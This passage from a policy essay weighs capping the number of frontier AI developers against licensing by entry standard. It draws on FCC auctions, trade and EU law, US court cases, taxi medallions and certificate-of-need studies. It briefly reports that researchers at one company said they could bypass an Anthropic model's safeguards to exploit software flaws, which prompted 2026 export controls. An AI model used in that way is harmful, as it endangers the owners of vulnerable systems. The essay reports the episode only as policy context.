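A short license term lets the government correct mistakes and gives excluded companies another chance, but a long term gives the holder more to lose. Suppose a license earns its holder $20 billion a year, and the shortcut described earlier has an expected gain of $9 billion and a 10 percent chance of losing the license. With ten years left, the license is worth $200 billion, so the expected loss is $20 billion and the company refuses the shortcut, as before. With four years left, the license is worth $80 billion, so the expected loss is only $8 billion and the company takes the shortcut.

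A ten-year place that can't be renewed would therefore encourage care for the first six years and recklessness for the last four. The recklessness might be most dangerous near the end of the term, when models are likely to be most powerful. A holder that expects renewal for good conduct still has something to lose. But if renewal is nearly certain, Juniper may never get a place.

For more than twenty years, the FCC tried to be fair to both incumbents and challengers. *The Comparative Renewal Process*, by Tollin and Kirk, explains that when a challenger applied for an incumbent's license, the agency held a full hearing to compare the incumbent's record with the challenger's written plan, and that these cases consumed enormous resources. American law later allowed auctions for new licenses but not for renewals, which favors incumbents even more.

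For frontier AI, the safest compromise is probably to judge the incumbent alone. If it has kept to the safety conditions, it renews its license at a price based on the latest auction. Otherwise, the government auctions the license to companies that meet the standard. Juniper would get fewer chances to win a license than under regular auctions, but incumbents would have a reason to keep to the conditions until their terms ended. If the terms ended in different years, the government would not have to replace every developer at once.

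### Resale and mergers

Resale can undo the government's allocation, whatever method it used. Suppose Juniper, a careful company, wins a license in a lottery that has no safety requirement. The license is worth 60 to Juniper and 85 to Alder, a careless company, so both gain if Juniper sells it for 70. If the law requires every holder to spend 40 on safety, the license is still worth 60 to Juniper, which already spends that much, but only 55 to Alder, so Juniper keeps it. The safety conditions therefore have to apply to whoever holds the license, and a buyer should pass the same inspection as an original applicant.

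Kwerel and Strack favor resale because it corrects mistakes and lets licenses move as circumstances change. They argue that banning resale would only hide the windfall that comes with a free license, since the winner could still collect it as profit. Regulators could instead allow resale only after a waiting period. In 1993 the FCC proposed lengthening the time that the winner of a hearing had to run its station before transferring it (FCC 1998). In AI, a waiting period would discourage speculators but might leave a license with a company that could no longer afford good security.

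A merger between two license holders is more serious under a cap than in an open market, because no newcomer can replace the company that disappears. If two of three developers merged, only two would remain, and one of them would hold two licenses. Radio regulators have limited how many licenses one company may hold in a market. An AI law could similarly allow one license per company and require a merged firm to give up the other for a new auction. Regulators would also have to watch for looser ties, such as shared investors. If one investor owned 40 percent of each of the three developers, they might compete much less than legislators had intended.

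### Reserved places and the number itself

Some developers might deserve a place without bidding for it. The FCC's auctions excluded licenses for public safety radio and noncommercial educational broadcasting, whose users would rarely outbid a phone company. A government AI laboratory would also have difficulty outbidding private companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that entry by a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some environments, which is a reason to reserve a place for one. With the safety requirement of 40 in the example, reserving one of the two places would leave Juniper alone with the other, at a price of 55, and the Treasury would get 45 less.

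A government might also reserve licenses for companies that invent something useful, such as a better way to inspect models. The FCC had a "pioneer preference" that guaranteed licenses to companies with new technology. A letter reproduced in *FCC Implementation of Spectrum Auctions* (1994) questions a plan to give four companies large licenses for free when everyone else had begun to pay. A publicly known discount would be easier to defend than a free license worth billions.

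Foreign developers raise a harder problem, because countries would have to divide the licenses before any company could bid. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal for an international slowdown, raises a similar dispute because it would limit each country's robots and AI chips. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the plan, finds no obvious formula for setting those limits. China would do badly if limits based on population reduced its lead in robots, and the United States would object to limits based on what each country already had. Compromise would be even harder with only three or five licenses, which can't be split. An American cap could avoid the dispute by reserving one license for a developer from an allied country, if the allies accepted a single license between them.

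Someone must also choose the number of licenses and adjust it as circumstances change. In the 1970s some people thought AT&T should be the only American cellular company because it had developed the idea, according to RCR Wireless' *Cellular licenses*. The FCC instead allowed two companies per market and later added more to encourage competition. An increase hurts companies that paid more because licenses were scarce, so they will resist it. The law should therefore warn bidders that the number may rise and that they won't be compensated if it does. Lowering the number is easiest when a license expires, because the government can choose not to sell it again.

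The body that sets the number of licenses shouldn't receive the money from selling them. In the example, if every company must spend 40 on safety and the valuations stay the same, selling one place raises 55, selling two raises 100 and selling three raises 120. Selling four raises nothing, because there is a place for every company and none has to bid. A finance ministry that kept the money would want three places even if safety officials could supervise four. The sums could be large enough to matter, since the Congressional Budget Office expected $27 billion from the FCC's early auction program, far more than almost anyone had predicted. A later section covers New York's taxi medallions, which show what can happen when a city sells a limited number of licenses.

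### What has been proposed for AI

No one seems to have published a proposal to auction a fixed number of places for frontier developers, or to allocate them by any of the other four methods. The nearest proposals limit something other than the number of developers.

Plan A would cap the production of robots and computing power. Its permits "are sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded," according to the passage quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). The state would give the revenue to citizens as a dividend, so the public would share the rent. But like the tradable permits for training computation discussed earlier, these permits would not fix the number of companies. *AI Cap-and-Trade* covers only the running of models and gives its allowances away, partly because companies might otherwise move abroad. A company that lost an auction and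 could train only in another country would be more likely to move.

Belfield's allied partnership would receive the newest chips first, so the recipient of this scarce resource is chosen in advance. The AI Futures Project's domestic proposals would bind every frontier company equally. A worked example assumes three companies, but the proposals don't explain how the United States would get from five to three.

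That transition is the largest gap. A losing incumbent would still have trained models, thousands of customers, and engineers who knew how to build the next generation of models. The government would have to decide whether the company could keep improving its old models, whether it could sell its weights to a winner, and how to keep its chips from speeding up the three remaining developers. Radio offers little guidance because a company that loses a frequency has to stop broadcasting on it, while a company that loses the right to train still has its models.

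## Which design is fairer and legally sounder

Under an entry standard, an official who rejects Juniper, the imaginary newcomer, writes to tell it which safety condition it failed, while under a developer cap the official may write only that no places are left.

Lawyers treat the two letters differently because a judge can check different things in each. With the first, she can compare Juniper's security with the written condition. With the second, she can only ask whether the government had a good reason for the number of places and whether officials gave them out properly, so the facts about Juniper don't matter.

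Refusing a company because the places are gone can still be fair, just as a ferry captain can fairly leave the 201st passenger on the dock when the boat holds 200. A cap on developers might have a similar reason. In the earlier example of five companies that each carry a 1 percent risk, a sixth equally careful one would raise the chance of at least one catastrophe from about 4.9 percent to about 5.9 percent. A government that had promised to keep that chance below 5 percent could honestly tell Juniper that it was as safe as the others but that admitting it would break the promise.

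Juniper could then ask why it should be the one to stay out. The regulator could answer that if it held a lottery or regularly reopened the places, because everyone would face the same odds, but not if it gave the places to whoever already had them.

### World trade rules

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also treat limits on the number of suppliers differently from licensing conditions. Article XVI of the *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS) lists measures that a country may not adopt in a sector it has agreed to open, unless it reserved the right in advance. The first is "limitations on the number of service suppliers", including quotas, monopolies and tests of economic need. Article VI, which is more lenient, covers licensing conditions. It is meant to ensure that criteria are objective, transparent and no stricter than quality requires, and it gives suppliers a right to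 prompt review of decisions that affect them.

Pauwelyn (2005), in *Rien ne Va Plus*, uses banks to explain the difference. A limit of ten new banks keeps out the eleventh whatever it does, but any bank that raises enough money can meet a minimum-capital rule. The limit breaks Article XVI even if it treats foreign and domestic banks alike, and Pauwelyn considers it, on its face, blatant protection for existing banks.

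No trade panel appears to have ruled on a cap for AI developers, so how these rules would apply to one has to be inferred. An American cap on training might fall outside Article XVI, because it would not stop a French company from training a model in France and selling it to Americans. But that would be a large loophole, and if Congress closed it by banning sales of models from unlicensed developers, the law would look much more like a limit on suppliers. A ceiling on training computation might be safer legally, because a footnote to Article XVI exempts limits on a service's inputs from the ban on limiting its output, and computation is arguably an input.

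A very strict safety standard could also be challenged under trade law. In 2005 the WTO ruled against a US ban on online gambling in a case brought by Antigua and Barbuda. Its appeals judges treated the ban as a market-access restriction, like a quota. Pauwelyn thinks they were wrong, because the American laws regulated how companies could offer gambling, and a regulation doesn't become a quota just because it keeps some suppliers out. If the judges were right, a foreign government could argue that a safety standard nobody can meet is a quota of zero.

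GATS has exceptions for measures necessary to protect human life or public order, but a country that relies on them must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries. The American defense of the gambling laws ultimately failed on this condition because the judges weren't convinced that the United States treated foreign and domestic companies equally in betting on horse races. A cap that reserved every place for American companies would be open to the same objection, even if everyone agreed that three developers were safer than six.

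A security exception also lets a country take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security, but only in connection with military supplies, nuclear materials, or war and other international emergencies. AI isn't on the list, so a government would have to argue that frontier models supply its armed forces or that an emergency exists. In 2019 a WTO panel hearing a dispute between Ukraine and Russia applied a matching clause for trade in goods and decided that the panel itself could judge whether there was an emergency. The United States has long maintained that each country decides this alone.

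A country that expects to lose a trade dispute over a cap can withdraw its commitment, but it must give three months' notice and negotiate compensation with the countries affected. If it refuses to provide the compensation an arbitrator sets, those countries may withdraw equivalent benefits. Trade law would therefore probably make a cap harder to adopt, but not impossible.

### European rules

Under the European Union's Services Directive, a member state may require a permit only if the requirement doesn't discriminate, serves an important public interest, and achieves something that a milder measure couldn't. For example, a milder measure is inadequate if it relies on an inspection after the fact that would come too late. Supporters of licensing frontier AI make a similar argument, because a later inspection couldn't undo a catastrophe.

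The conditions for a permit must be clear, objective and public in advance. Officials must grant the permit to any applicant who meets them. If they refuse, they must give full reasons, which the applicant can challenge in court. These rules come close to defining an entry standard, which is the normal case in European law.

Limits on numbers are the exception, and a member state that keeps one has to show that it is non-discriminatory, necessary and proportionate. Public safety is an accepted reason for a limit, so the harder part of defending a cap on AI developers would be showing that a less restrictive rule wouldn't work. A lawyer for Juniper could cite Gan's model of the AI race, in which a common rule allowing a one-year delay cut the risk of catastrophe slightly more than a cap of two developers did, without closing any company. The government would do better to rely on the shortage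 of inspectors, or on its own inability to defend more than a few companies from spies, because it could document both.

*Limited Authorisations Between EU and Domestic Law* (Wolswinkel, van Ommeren and den Ouden, 2019) points out that a cap forces officials to choose between suitable candidates. When the number of permits is limited by scarce natural resources or technical capacity, the directive requires an impartial and well-publicized selection. The permit must last for a limited time, and its holder may not get automatic renewal or any other advantage over challengers. It is unclear whether a shortage of inspectors counts as limited technical capacity. If it does, a member state could hardly give the places to incumbents, or renew a place merely because its holder had behaved well.

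Some other details would matter for an AI license:

- Competitors may not take part in decisions on individual applications, which would keep OpenAI off a board that judged Juniper.
- Application charges may not exceed the cost of processing. A state that auctioned places for billions would have to explain why the price wasn't such a charge.
- If officials miss their deadline, the applicant normally gets the permit, as a developer could release its model under OpenAI's blueprint. A state can make a different rule when the public interest requires it, and for frontier AI it surely would.

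If France alone capped the number of its AI developers, Juniper could use all these arguments. If the European Union adopted the cap, the directive would no longer help Juniper, because more specific European legislation overrides it. Juniper would have to rely on the broader principles in the EU treaties, and a court would probably give the legislators more discretion.

### American law

American courts are more tolerant of limits on competition. In *New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on food carts in the French Quarter that exempted vendors who had worked there for at least eight years. Only two vendors qualified. The city had a plausible reason, preserving the look of the neighborhood, and the Court required little more. If Congress capped the number of frontier developers to prevent catastrophes and said so, the courts would probably uphold the cap. That is an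 inference too, but a fairly safe one. The harder disputes would be over how officials applied the cap.

In the 1940s, two Michigan companies applied for the same radio frequency. Fetzer Broadcasting wanted to build a station in Grand Rapids, and Ashbacker Radio wanted to move its existing Muskegon station to that frequency. The FCC gave Fetzer the license without a hearing and scheduled a hearing for Ashbacker. In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled for Ashbacker because the law entitled applicants to a hearing before the FCC denied their applications, and a hearing was of little use once another company had the frequency.

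This is why the FCC had to compare applicants. The decision interpreted the Communications Act, so it wouldn't automatically govern an AI law. But if Congress capped AI developers, promised rejected applicants a hearing and provided no other method of choosing among them, a court would probably follow the same reasoning and bar officials from filling the third place while Juniper was still waiting to be heard. An entry standard avoids this problem because licensing Alder doesn't stop Juniper from getting a license. The problem could return if assessors became so scarce that approving one company meant delaying another for years.

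Congress could avoid the comparison by requiring a lottery or an auction. It could also let officials reject some applicants by rule. In *United States v. Storer Broadcasting* (1956), the Supreme Court allowed the FCC to turn away, without a full hearing, companies that already owned the maximum number of stations.

Congress may delegate the details of a law to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Courts have rarely struck down a law for lacking one, and last did so in 1935. If Congress wrote the cap's number into the statute, there would be little to challenge on this ground. If it instead told an agency to license "an appropriate number" of developers, a challenger could ask what made a number appropriate. A law that told the agency to license as many developers as it could inspect would be easier to defend.

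The president probably couldn't create a cap alone. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic importance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that full licensing would almost certainly need a new law. It finds some partial substitutes, including the Defense Production Act, which lets the president allocate scarce materials for national defense. In theory, he could reserve chips for companies that met safety conditions, or order the others to give priority to less dangerous work. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and Congress had renewed the act only through September 2025.

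Delegating to private companies is riskier. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their smaller competitors. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA, the securities industry's own regulator and the model for Demis Hassabis's proposal, probably couldn't expel a firm before the government could review the decision. A law that gave private assessors the final word on Juniper's license might fail for similar reasons. The law would be much safer if the assessors only advised a government official.

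**Antitrust.** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would break antitrust law if they agreed to keep everyone else out of frontier AI. An act of Congress that excluded everyone else would not, because antitrust law restrains companies and not Congress. Companies may also lobby for such an act. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railroads hadn't broken antitrust law by campaigning for rules that hurt truckers, even though the railroads wanted to damage a competitor.

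The Defense Production Act offers a middle route by giving companies a defense against antitrust suits when they make a voluntary agreement with the president's approval. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that such agreements could cover shared safety standards or a set pace for larger training runs, and could amount to a voluntary form of licensing. Critics already call pacing agreements cartels. The president's approval would remove some of the legal risk, but newcomers would have had no part in writing the agreement and Congress would not have voted on it.

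### Who wants the rules

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it mainly serves their interests. Established companies want control over entry more than subsidies, because a subsidy would soon attract new companies to share it. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not approved a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the early 1930s, states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where railroads carried freight over long distances, which made trucks less of a threat to the railroads.

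Suppose three licensed developers split $60 billion a year equally, and raising the cap to six would split the same total six ways. Each incumbent would lose $10 billion a year, so it could reasonably spend billions to keep the cap at three. The gains from a higher cap would be spread among newcomers that don't exist yet and millions of customers who might each save a few dollars. Stigler's theory predicts that the incumbents would usually win.

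An entry standard can serve incumbents too, though less obviously. They know more about frontier models than officials do, and Smith notes that the federal government lacks expertise in machine learning. A company could suggest a testing requirement that sounds sensible but matches its own procedures and takes a competitor two years to copy, and hardly anyone outside the industry would notice.

The first big argument about this began in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to create an agency that could issue and revoke AI licenses. Microsoft soon proposed licenses for "highly capable" models. According to Axios, smaller companies and researchers feared that they couldn't afford to comply. IBM called licensing "an enormous obstacle". Stability AI, which made open models, was wary of a cutoff that let a handful of firms continue cutting-edge research and shut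 out most others. Senator Josh Hawley, who supported licensing, said that a system only the biggest companies could handle would defeat the purpose.

Altman could have asked for licensing to keep competitors out or because he really thought the technology was dangerous, so the request alone is weak evidence of his motives. OpenAI's later behavior is better evidence, though it is mixed. In 2023 Paul Barrett, of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, predicted that the companies would find fault with every specific bill. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would let the government test models but not block them, which is much weaker than what Altman had asked for. If OpenAI had wanted licensing mainly as a barrier to competitors, it would probably have kept asking for it. But it might have acted as it did if it wanted to look responsible without giving up much.

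In December 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss on her podcast that Biden administration officials had warned him that spring not to fund AI startups. By his account, they expected only two or three large companies to develop AI, working closely with a government that would control them and shield them from competition. That arrangement would have capped the number of developers without a vote.

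Andreessen said he was paraphrasing, and officials from that administration have disputed his account. He also invests in startups and was explaining why he had supported Donald Trump. The administration's public policy did not limit the number of developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies training the most powerful models to report their plans, security measures and test results to the Department of Commerce. Officials may still have said what Andreessen remembers, but if they did intend to choose which companies could compete, they had not written that into any rule a startup could read or challenge. This is a good argument for requiring any such limit to be set by statute.

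### June and July 2026

In the summer of 2026 the US government decided when the public could use some frontier models. It had no cap on developers and no published safety standard.

- **June 2.** President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking.
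- **June 12.** The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export license before any foreign person could use two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that same week, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.
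- **June 26.** A second letter let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 but left Fable 5 restricted. The same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Altman said the company had planned an open launch and had limited it at the government's request.
- **June 30.** The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models after a review, as Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported.
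- **July 8.** Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary testing framework but didn't publish it.

The administration gave security reasons. Another American company had told officials that its researchers could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's model and use it to find and exploit unknown software flaws. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who said Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response to the problem had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic called the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

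Outsiders couldn't tell who was right, because the government never published the first letter. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, wrote three days later that a security researcher who had seen the work disputed that it was a "jailbreak". Another report, based on a single source, suggested that officials worried that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Hoefer also warned that enforcement decisions like this one accumulate until they work as a rule, without anyone asking the public to comment.

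Export law was poorly suited to the job. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes two legal grounds in the letter, the power to put temporary controls on emerging technologies and the power to require licenses when an item might reach a hostile country's military intelligence. The department had not treated access to a model as an export before. The rules generally don't cover software that a company has already published, so the department could more easily stop a cautious company that kept its weights private than one that had given them away.

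Companies also have little recourse under export law, because Congress exempted most export decisions from the usual court review of government agencies. The table compares that summer's approvals with the two formal designs.

| | Developer cap | Entry standard | Approvals of June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company can read in advance | How many places exist | The safety conditions | Nothing specific |
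| Reason for a refusal | No place is free | The condition it failed | National security, in an unpublished letter |
| What it can do next | Wait or compete for a place | Fix the fault and reapply | Negotiate |
| What a court can check | How officials chose the winners | Whether the facts support the refusal | Very little |

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, the researcher who proposed private certification, argued that it would lead to compulsory licensing in practice. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, published on June 26, he wrote that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. He doubted that the administration could write good requirements soon. Officials had hired an expert to run the government's AI testing body and fired him within days, and the rest of its staff had reportedly spent much of the crisis under orders to stop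 work.

Ball also pointed out that delay is unusually costly in this business because a company recovers much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts twenty weeks, an 18-day suspension like Anthropic's uses up about an eighth of it. He was equally worried that if only organizations the government trusted could use the best models in the meantime, access would go mostly to people who already had power.

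Ball was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in quicker approvals. But he called the government's security concerns serious and criticized people who had spent the previous year playing them down. He also rejected Andreessen's view that those who had warned about AI risks were to blame for the crackdown.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, agreed that this was licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's cooperation was hardly voluntary, since it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over whether the company was a "supply chain risk". The think tank says that if the criteria are secret, officials could give one political party early access to a new model, or hold back a company while approving a competitor in which the president's family had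 invested. It doesn't claim that either had happened.

The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified and that another president might have done the same. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, but only if the government discloses them, courts can review them, and Congress can overrule them.

The administration's approach had the advantage of speed. GPT-5.6 was cleared for a broad launch 12 days after its limited release, and both Anthropic models were back within three weeks, far sooner than an assessor with a nine-month queue would have allowed. If a model really could break into thousands of systems, officials couldn't have waited a year to write a rule. These are good reasons for an emergency power, but much weaker reasons for keeping the criteria secret once the emergency is over.

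### An honest number

Supporters of a cap can also cite the summer of 2026 to argue, on grounds of fairness, that officials will limit the number of frontier developers one way or another and that Congress should at least do it openly. If a law sets the number at three, every voter can see who benefits and every legislator has a recorded vote to defend, whereas the sponsors of a safety standard that only three companies can meet can claim that the field is open to all.

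A published cap could also be better for Juniper. Suppose it spends $200 million over two years preparing to meet a standard that, in practice, only the three largest companies can pass. Under a cap with no free place, it would have known from the start to spend the money on something else. Investors could plan around a published number more easily than around a standard whose real difficulty they discovered only when their company failed.

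This is a good argument against a dishonest standard, but a weaker one for a cap. If eight companies could meet the conditions, a cap of three would openly refuse five of them through no fault of their own. Openness also doesn't stop lobbying. The railroads in the 1961 case campaigned for laws that legislators passed in public, and the companies that benefited from a cap of three would have every reason to defend that number.

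A better approach is to make it harder to use an entry standard as a hidden cap. The law could require officials to publish how many companies applied, how many passed, how long each one waited and which conditions the others failed. If no newcomer had passed after, say, three years, Congress would have to vote on whether to make the standard easier to meet, pay for more assessors, or keep the number of developers unchanged and defend it as a cap.

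## What happened with taxis and heart surgery

There is no known cap on AI developers to study, but governments have limited the number of providers in other trades. Some later removed the limits, so researchers can compare outcomes with and without them. Taxis show how scarce licenses affect the people who own them and those who want them. In heart surgery, researchers can use death rates to check whether patients were safer with fewer providers.

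### New York's medallions

In the early 1930s New York had about 30,000 taxi drivers and, at times, more cabs than passengers. In 1937 the city limited the number of medallions, the permits that yellow cabs need. A medallion had no market value for the first nine years. Rosenthal reported in The New York Times that one cost about $200,000 in 2002 and that the price had passed $1 million by 2014.

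Scarcity made medallions valuable, but lending drove much of the later rise in price. Rosenthal found that banks and private lenders pushed risky loans on drivers who often didn't understand the terms, and that some industry leaders overpaid for medallions to raise the price of the rest. The city also had a stake in high prices. The drivers' union, the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, writes in *Medallion Debt Crisis* that the city capped the number of cabs and set the opening bid when it auctioned new medallions. An official who warned that a million dollars was too much would have undermined the city's own sales.

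The cap on yellow cabs didn't cover Uber and Lyft. Yellow cabs gave 13 million rides in January 2013 and 6.7 million in January 2019, according to the Brooklyn Eagle (2025). *Distressed Drivers* (Jacobs, 2022) describes how the price of a medallion fell to around $150,000. A driver who had borrowed $800,000 to buy one would still have owed $650,000 after selling it.

Many owner-drivers lost their homes. In *Comptroller Stringer Announces Support for New York Taxi Workers Alliance Proposal* (2020), the city's chief financial officer cited the deaths of nine drivers in twelve months and backed a plan for the city to guarantee the loans. WNYC's *How A 2-Week Hunger Strike By New York City Cab Drivers* credits the strike with winning the drivers debt relief.

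AI companies borrow to build data centers, though their position differs from that of indebted cab drivers. If only three companies could train frontier models, lenders would count on the profits that the cap protected, and they too would object if the government considered licensing a fourth.

### Ireland removes its limit and brings it back

Ireland has tried both designs in the same market. According to the Irish Examiner's *Political push behind deregulation*, taxi drivers won a court case in 1978 to restrict their numbers, and local authorities issued very few licenses, or "plates", for the next two decades. Then the economy boomed. A student paper by Daly notes that employment in the Dublin area grew by about 65,000 between 1991 and 1996, and that stricter drink-driving laws also increased demand for taxis. A 1998 report estimated that the city was short of about 2,000 taxis. Other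 reports from the time concluded that foreign governments used taxi licensing to maintain the standard of cars and drivers, while Ireland used it to limit supply.

In January 2000 the Irish government announced about 3,100 new taxi licenses for Dublin, which would have more than doubled the total, and planned to give them to people who already had one. Hackney drivers, who could take bookings by phone but couldn't pick up passengers on the street, went to court, and that October the High Court of Ireland (2000) ruled in their favor. As The Irish Times' *Judge's ruling seen as prising open the door to taxi deregulation* explained the next day, the government had no power to reserve new licenses for existing holders. Later that year the government abolished the limit on licenses. About 3,000 taxi drivers marched on parliament, and some broke through police lines.

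Over the next decade the number of taxis rose from 5,000 to more than 25,000, and passengers spent less time waiting for one. The Australian Taxi Industry Association, which had little reason to like open entry, accepts this in its *Competition and Regulation Report* (2011), but adds that drivers spent more time waiting for passengers. Irish drivers worked more shifts and longer hours in 2008 than in 2005, and more of them worked over 70 hours a week. The association also cites a British study in which the cost of drivers' idle time far outweighed what passengers gained.

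What happened to quality is less clear. Long hours are a reason to worry about tired drivers, but we can't infer the number of accidents from them.

Existing license holders lost heavily. Drivers said in the Irish Examiner's *High Court dismisses case challenging deregulation of taxi market* that the value of their licenses had fallen from almost €100,000 to practically nothing. Three of them sued, but the High Court refused them damages, according to Irish Legal News' *Taxi drivers lose High Court challenge against liberalisation of licensing regulations*. The size of the loss shows how tight the limit had been. An OECD paper on Irish taxis treats the value of a license as a measure of how much income a limit transfers from passengers to license holders.

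In 2010 the government stopped issuing new licenses again, except for wheelchair-accessible taxis. The economist Paul Gorecki argued that the freeze favored license holders and did little to achieve its stated purpose of increasing the number of accessible taxis. He was unsure whether the long waits of the 1990s would return, and suggested that a rejected applicant might again win in court.

Barrett's *Regulatory Capture, Property Rights and Taxi Deregulation* treats the Irish case as an example of the regulatory capture that Stigler described. The freeze adds to Stigler's theory by showing how new entrants' interests can change. A driver who got a license in 2005 because entry was open had, by 2010, the same reason to want it closed as the drivers who had marched to keep him out. If an entry standard admitted eight AI developers, the last to qualify might soon ask Congress to cap the number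 at eight.

### Why fewer heart centers might be safer

In a coronary bypass operation, a surgeon uses a piece of vein or artery from another part of the body to carry blood around a blockage near the heart. In many American states, a hospital can't start offering the operation until officials agree that the area needs another program. The laws that require this approval, called *certificate-of-need* laws, are a form of the "economic need" test described at the start.

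New York passed the first certificate-of-need law in 1964, and a federal law of the 1970s pushed nearly every other state to follow. Congress withdrew its support in 1986. *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that 35 states and Washington, D.C., still had some version in January 2024. The laws were mainly meant to control costs, since legislators feared that competing hospitals would buy expensive equipment and then look for patients to use it on.

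The safety argument is that a team that operates every day has more practice, so it should notice trouble sooner than one that operates once a week. *Volume-based referral for cardiovascular procedures in the United States*, a study of about 1.5 million bypass patients between 1998 and 2001, found that the odds of dying in the hospital were 16 percent higher at low-volume hospitals. If every hospital had to do at least 450 bypasses a year, about 144,000 patients a year would have to go elsewhere, and an estimated 619 more of them would survive, or about one for every 230 moved. That estimate is a best case, because it assumes that the move harms nobody and that practice explains the whole difference between hospitals. Some of the difference may arise because doctors send patients to hospitals that are already good.

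*Mortality in Medicare Beneficiaries Following Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (Vaughan-Sarrazin, Hannan and colleagues, 2002) is the best-known evidence for certificate-of-need laws. It covers 911,407 patients aged 65 or older who had bypass operations at 1,063 hospitals between 1994 and 1999. Twenty-seven states (counting Washington, D.C.) had a law throughout that period, 18 had none, and six had one for part of it. In the states without a law, 5.1 percent of patients died in the hospital or within 30 days, compared with 4.4 percent in the states that had one throughout. Adjusted for patients' age and health, the odds of death were 22 percent higher in states without a law.

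The laws also seemed to work as their supporters expected. The average hospital did 191 of these operations a year in states with a law and 104 in states without one. In states that repealed their laws during the study, the share of patients going to low-volume hospitals tripled.

This result strongly favors the case for an AI cap. But states with and without these laws differ in many other ways, such as how far patients live from a hospital, and no study can adjust for all of them. The six states that had the law for only part of the period also don't fit the theory well. Their unadjusted death rate was 4.3 percent, the lowest of the three groups.

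### The studies that disagree

DiSesa, O'Brien, Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues (2006), in *Contemporary Impact of State Certificate-of-Need Regulations for Cardiac Surgery*, used surgeons' clinical records, which describe patients' health in more detail than insurance claims do. They compared 314,710 bypass operations in states with a certificate-of-need law to 280,512 in states without one, from 2000 to 2003. Hospitals were again busier in states with the law, but 2.52 percent of patients died there and 2.62 percent elsewhere, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for patients' health and region, the laws seemed to have a slight benefit, but it was no longer statistically significant once they also accounted for other differences between states.

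Comparing the same state before and after a repeal avoids some of this difficulty. Ho, Ku-Goto and Jollis (2009) used Medicare records from 1989 to 2002 and found that death rates from bypass surgery fell in states that dropped their laws, relative to states that kept them. More hospitals offered the operation and each did fewer, while the statewide total stayed the same. The advantage faded after about five years, but Courtemanche and Garuccio point out that this was mostly because the estimates became less precise.

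Pennsylvania repealed its law in December 1996. *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry* (Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad, 2009) examined the effects. The number of hospitals offering bypass surgery rose from 43 to 63 by 2003, as 23 programs opened and three older ones closed. A comparison with New York and New Jersey, which kept their laws, suggests that the repeal caused between 10 and 16 of the openings. The study used detailed records of 89,406 operations by 303 surgeons in five of the years between 1994 and 2003.

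The number of operations didn't rise, and the state gained only about 10 surgeons, or 5 percent. The main change was in which surgeons did the operations. Cutler and colleagues argue that when a few hospitals control a market, they hold back from competing for the best surgeons because they are scarce and expensive to bid for. A new hospital has more reason to go after them. Where new hospitals did up to a tenth of an area's operations, the typical top surgeon's market share rose by 2.6 percentage points compared with an ordinary surgeon's, a large shift given that top surgeons' average share was only 4.9 percent.

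Patients became less likely to have the operation at a hospital that did more than 200 a year, and more likely to have a surgeon who did at least 100. These results depend on the cutoffs chosen, but they suggest that a state can lose busy hospitals without losing busy surgeons. *Certificate of need laws*, a review of this research, gives risk-adjusted death rates of 2.04 percent at the new hospitals and 2.17 percent at the old ones, although the old ones did more than twice as many operations each.

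Cutler and colleagues estimate that about 11 more patients a year survived. They then compare that with the cost of opening the new programs:

- Each new program cost $12 million to $14 million. Ten to twenty of them cost $120 million to $280 million, or about $8 million to $19 million a year over 15 years.
- Eleven survivors, each living about eight more years in slightly imperfect health, gain the equivalent of 79 healthy years.
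- Each healthy year therefore costs between $101,000 and $236,000. Economists typically value one at $100,000 to $250,000.

So the repeal's gains and losses were roughly equal. They warn that bypass surgery was a mature technology by then, and that practice might matter more, or less, with a newer one. Pennsylvania also began publishing surgeons' results during these years, which may have helped hospitals decide whom to hire.

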